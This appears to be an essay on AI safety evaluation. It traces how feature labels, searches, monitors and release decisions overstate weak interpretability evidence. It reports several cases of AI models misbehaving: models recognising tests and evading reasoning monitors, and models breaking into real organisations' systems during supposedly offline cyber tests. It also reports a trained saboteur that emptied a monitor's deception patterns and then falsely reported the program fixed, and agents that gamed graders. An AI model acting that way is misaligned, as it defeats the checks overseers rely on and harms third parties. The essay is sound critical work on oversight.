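The three sources of evidence do not include interpretability. OpenAI thinks they provide stronger evidence together than any one could alone, and it uses warning signs during training to help decide whether a run should continue. All three depend largely on what a model does or writes, so a model that recognises tests or conceals its reasoning could make all of them less reliable.

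That weakness seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released the model with additional safeguards. The stakes were substantial because OpenAI judged that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

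A method that reads activations might still work on a model that has learned to control what it says. For a release decision, the useful experiment would be to take models that pass the behavioural tests despite a known hidden flaw and measure how many the method catches. That detection rate would show what internal evidence adds to the tests companies already run. An estimate that the method is "likely, though not certain" to detect misaligned models in general does not provide that rate.

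## How high-stakes claims come to rest on weak checks

Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty when it made that estimate. Claims can also reach a release committee without their stated uncertainty, even if nobody along the way misreports anything.

### From a label to a verdict

Suppose a company's labelling program reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature "deception". An analyst searches the catalogue for that word and its synonyms, and sends a colleague a list of eight deception features. The colleague runs the new model through ten thousand test conversations and reports that none of the eight activated. A manager then writes in the release document that the model is not deceptive.

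| Who | What they pass on | What the evidence supports | What they add without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling program | "Deception" | The texts that activate the feature most strongly are about deception | The feature also activates when the model itself deceives someone |
| Analyst | "These are the deception features" | These features have labels that match the search | No other feature matters |
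| Tester | "None of them activated" | None of the eight rose above the cut-off in these conversations | The model had occasion to deceive, and deceiving would have activated a feature on the list |
| Manager | "The model is not deceptive" | The tester's report | The result holds for the whole model in every conversation |

Each person's work is good enough for some purpose. The label would help someone browse, and the list would be a sensible start to a research project. The problem arises when someone treats the previous person's output as an established fact.

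Invented figures illustrate how weak the evidence for the final sentence is. Suppose the model does deceive people in some situations. Suppose also that the list includes the relevant feature with probability 0.8, that this feature activates on the model's own deception with probability 0.5, and that the test conversations provoke the deception with probability 0.5. The check would then detect the deception with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the clean result favours the absence of deception by at most 1.25 to 1. A reader who began with a probability of 0.9 that the model was not deceptive should end at about 0.92, but the manager's sentence suggests something close to certainty.

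### What a label search leaves out

The analyst's step is the easiest to overlook, because a list of eight features looks complete whether or not it is. Suppose the catalogue contains ten relevant features, and a label search finds each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107.

The analyst gets a complete list about 11% of the time and misses two features on average. The search would have to find each feature with a probability of about 0.99 to have a 90% chance of producing a complete list.

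An incomplete list can still be useful. If every instance of deception activates three of the ten features, the search misses all three less than 1% of the time. If each kind of deception activates only one feature, the search misses that feature 20% of the time. Feature absorption makes the second case more likely, since a narrow feature can activate without the broad "deception" feature.

The assumption of independence may also be too optimistic. One program wrote all the labels, so any bias in its wording affects all of them. If it labels a group of relevant features "role-play" or "persuasion", a search for "deception" and its synonyms will miss the whole group.

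### Volume and cost

A person who spent five minutes reading each feature would need 83,333 hours to read a million of them, or about 42 working years of 2,000 hours. Reading the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 1,250 working years.

Cost also pushes companies towards automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give a rate of $150 an hour for their human researchers and about $4 an hour for an AI agent doing alignment research. At the human rate, reading a million features for five minutes each would cost $12.5 million.

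A person could check a random sample of 400 labels in about 33 hours and estimate the catalogue's overall error rate to within roughly five percentage points. But if the search missed 100 relevant features among the million, the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any of them.

A team therefore has to rely on automated labels to find candidates, but it can check the candidates itself before approving them, because reading the eight features on the analyst's list takes 40 minutes.

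### Deadlines

A release date gives everyone in the chain a reason to accept the claims they receive. Deadlines can also be set for better reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week after the company began looking, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that the real systems were part of a simulation.

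In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said, and that the wish to disclose promptly had limited its first analysis. Researchers had since shown the evidence from the most serious incident to separate copies of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

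The July report went from "the model wrote that this was a simulation" to "the model believed it". Going from "this feature activates on texts about deception" to "this feature detects deception" is a similar inference.

### Fluent explanations

A well-written explanation can also weaken a check. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a prompted version of Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor apparently treated this as true.

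Removing the reasoning does not always work. In another incident, the monitor probably raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It is safer to run the check both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

The same danger applies to people who read automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not, even if no AI system had tried to mislead them. This is an argument about future research programmes rather than a measurement, but it describes the four-step chain fairly well, because the manager's sentence can be wrong even if nobody in the chain deceives anyone.

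### Who chooses the tier

The people who want a release may also decide how much evidence it needs. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the claim about deception needs a likelihood ratio of 1,111 if it is the main ground for release but only 2.2 if it supports one alarm among several. A manager who puts the claim in the lower tier cuts the required evidence by a factor of about 500, though the results are the same. The choice may look reasonable because most releases involve several kinds of evidence and people can disagree about which was decisive.

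When results are ambiguous, developers can also let their preferences decide. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It trained another without those tasks and with rewards that discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it.

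Anthropic now thinks that removing the boundary training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The decision was defensible at the time, because the company had little evidence that the tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. But a difference within normal variation does not rule out real harm. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A similar experiment before the release might have changed the decision, but the company had less reason to run one because the results it already had allowed it to choose the version people liked.

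### The labelling regress

In the 2024 sketch of an interpretability safety case, a weaker model that showed no worrying ability to sabotage in tests labels the features. If the subtlest features need a stronger labeller, that model may also be able to mislabel them on purpose. The developer would then have to show that the labeller was not deceptive. If the developer did this by labelling the labeller's own features, it would need another model at least as strong. Anthropic recognises that this could create an "infinite regress". It also lists automated interpretability among the internal processes that a model could undermine to get an unsafe model released, potentially a version of itself.

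Models have already interfered with monitoring in experiments. One of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues was asked to fix a crashing program that scanned AI outputs for signs of misalignment. It made the functions that loaded the patterns for deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the program was fixed. Without those patterns, the program would have kept running but never reported deception.

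The researchers had trained that model to sabotage, so the example shows what a model could do rather than what ordinary models tend to do. But one of the benign models in the same study also gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes an October 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic disclosed that AI systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved.

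The regress may be less severe than it looks, because checking a label is often easier than writing one. A weak but trusted model might never generate the label "leaves out a fact that the reader would want", but it might still use that label to predict when the feature activates, and so could reject a strong model's false labels. It would not catch a label that was accurate on every test text but omitted one rare and important case.

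Anthropic suggests that weaker models might do part of the labelling. People could then relabel the features those models label badly. If the models failed on 1% of a million features, one person could relabel those 10,000 in about five months, at five minutes each. This depends on bad labels getting low scores, but Huang and colleagues found that many inaccurate labels had high scores.

### The transcripts that a search missed

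Anthropic ran into a problem like the analyst's incomplete list in July 2026, though outside interpretability. The review that uncovered the three break-ins began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic looked for evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 of them and identified all three incidents by the next day. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, the company relied on AI agents to search them.

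In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. Those runs also had internet access, and they included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task. The company disclosed this on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The July report dated the earliest incidents to April. This was true of the incidents the company had found, but not of all the incidents that had happened. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have corrected the mistake, because they did not include the fourth incident.

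Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search was much better designed. The first stage looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts, so the company no longer had to know in advance which evaluations had an open connection. People could not have replaced Claude in the second stage, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 380 working years.

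The clean result is still hard to interpret. Finding four known incidents out of four is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%, and all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence about how well the search finds other kinds of incidents. If the second stage read the models' reasoning, it might also have accepted too readily that a real system was simulated. Anthropic could test the search by adding a few hundred transcripts altered to include varied break-ins and counting how many it finds.

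### Delegating research to AI agents

The evidence on whether AI agents can take over this sort of work is mixed, partly because researchers have given them very different tasks.

Chen and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours per failure, the agents proposed training methods, tried them, and received scores from several benchmarks. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers considered this work comparatively safe to automate because fixed tests, rather than somebody's judgement of the agents' reports, determined whether a method worked.

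The researchers also had a monitor read each program before it ran. They excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating they missed. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and others had hidden a forbidden step from the automated review.

The best agent methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. A caption in Anthropic's summary says automated researchers closed 85% of the "deception safety gap" through iterative testing and human researchers closed 20%. Anyone who quotes only the caption will repeat the comparison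 without the main reason to distrust it.

A blog version of the work is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

Agents did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. Among other faults, the agents presented negative results as substantive findings when their experiments were too small to support them. A tester makes the same mistake by concluding that a problem is absent after a search that was unlikely to detect it.

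Automated review did rather well in this study. Over dozens of rounds, it never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same unpromising approach. A company can waste a good check in the same way if it responds to a failed test only by adding another sentence to the release document.

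Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging. Repeating one project with a different model produced similar failures. Their result is consistent with that of Chen and colleagues, whose agents had a numerical score to improve. Scoring a feature label on new texts also provides such a score. Deciding whether the feature would activate during a form of deception that nobody has seen is much closer to open-ended research. In the four-step chain, the company treats success at the first task as success at the second.

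In the January 2026 audit by Treutlein and colleagues, a person caught two saboteurs that the automated auditor's final report had missed. The auditor's summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, so a company that reads only the final report can miss warnings that its own tools have raised. The researchers think the auditor would have succeeded without human help if the comparison models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, so the failure may be less common in real audits.

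Adding a human reviewer to a check does not always help. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with AI assistance barely beat chance at recognising sabotaged safety research, while the best AI models did somewhat better.

### Checking a claim when its use changes

The easiest time for a company to stop a high-stakes claim from resting on weak checks is when someone wants to use the claim for something new. The company could store each label with its approved use and require further tests before a label approved for browsing is used in a monitor. Chen and colleagues enforced a similar rule for code. Each approval covered one exact version of a program, any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator would not score an unapproved method. A feature catalogue could similarly block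 the export of browsing labels to a monitoring system.

The further tests should cover whatever the next person will assume. The tester assumes that the analyst's list is complete, so the analyst could run a second search that doesn't depend on labels, such as one for features that activate when researchers instruct the model to lie. If this search also finds each relevant feature with probability 0.8, and the two searches miss features independently, the chance of finding any given feature rises to 0.96. The chance of a complete list rises from 11% to 66%, and a third such search would raise the chance of a complete list to 92%.

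The overlap between two searches also helps to estimate how many features both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose one search finds eight features, the other finds six, and four appear in both. The estimated total is

8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together, the two searches have found ten different features, so about two are probably still missing. If both searches tend to miss the same features, this estimate will be too low.

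### Keeping the limits with the claim

A claim is harder to overstate if its limits are stated in the same sentence. For example, in a post about attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) reports that it has done an "initial scan" of its evaluations and "currently" has no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them. A reader can tell that the search is unfinished, but not how likely it was to find anything.

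The tester in the four-step chain could also supply that information: "None of the eight listed features rose above the cut-off in 10,000 conversations. At least one did in 100 of 200 planted lies." The manager could still write "the model is not deceptive", but would have to delete figures that any reviewer could ask for.

Anthropic's September assessment shows that a summary can keep such limits. The company used natural language autoencoders to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoders' text indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic noted that the method can invent details and considered the result inconclusive on its own. In the summary table near the beginning of the assessment, it wrote only that the interpretability evidence "weakly suggests" a mismatch between the model's statements and its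 internal state, so readers who stop there still see the qualification.

### Fixing the tier in advance

A release team should choose the tier before it sees any results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write a short paper about each method before training began. The system then froze the text so that nobody could adjust the explanation to fit the outcome. A release team could similarly record which interpretability claims it may rely on, the tier and cut-off for each, and which results would stop the release.

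A rule written beforehand would have been useful when Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5. It could have stated how much worse the alignment scores were allowed to be in exchange for better usability, and required more runs if the difference was too small to measure. Anthropic could still have chosen the same version, but it would have had to collect more evidence or openly break its own rule.

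### Outside evaluators

Someone with no stake in the release date should check the tier and the evidence. The fourth incident shows one benefit of involving outsiders, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, before METR began its investigation.

Anthropic has used outside review before, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The terms for the cybersecurity incidents give METR more scope. According to Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access lets METR look for things that the company left out. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

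Outside evaluators make mistakes too. An outside partner built all the evaluations in which the four incidents occurred, and neither it nor Anthropic noticed the open internet connection. An outside evaluator would also need automated searches to cover hundreds of millions of transcripts. It could contribute most by choosing which samples people read and by planting test cases without telling the developer where they are.

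### Whether strict tiers slow safety work

All this checking takes time from people who have little to spare. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Anthropic's haste in July also did some good. The company contacted the affected organisations within four days of finding the break-ins, and the two it reached had not noticed them. They would have remained unaware for longer if it had first spent a month on a wider search.

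Tiers don't have to cause delays like that, because the required checks depend on how people use a claim. At the imaginary company, almost all of the million labels would stay in the browsing tier and need no further work. Testing the eight features in the monitor would take 16 working days if each took two. Anthropic could also have published its July findings on the same day with more cautious wording, such as "three incidents so far, in the runs that our search identified". Anthropic did state that the report reflected its current understanding and might change.

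The objection is stronger when a claim is the main ground for release, because a strict tier could then hold back for months a model that safety researchers may want to use in their own work. But they can use its research safely only if it is not deceiving them, and the company has not yet established that. In the meantime, the company could give the model tasks like those in the study by Chen and colleagues, where fixed tests decide whether a method works. It should not let the model label the features that will later serve as evidence of the model's own honesty.
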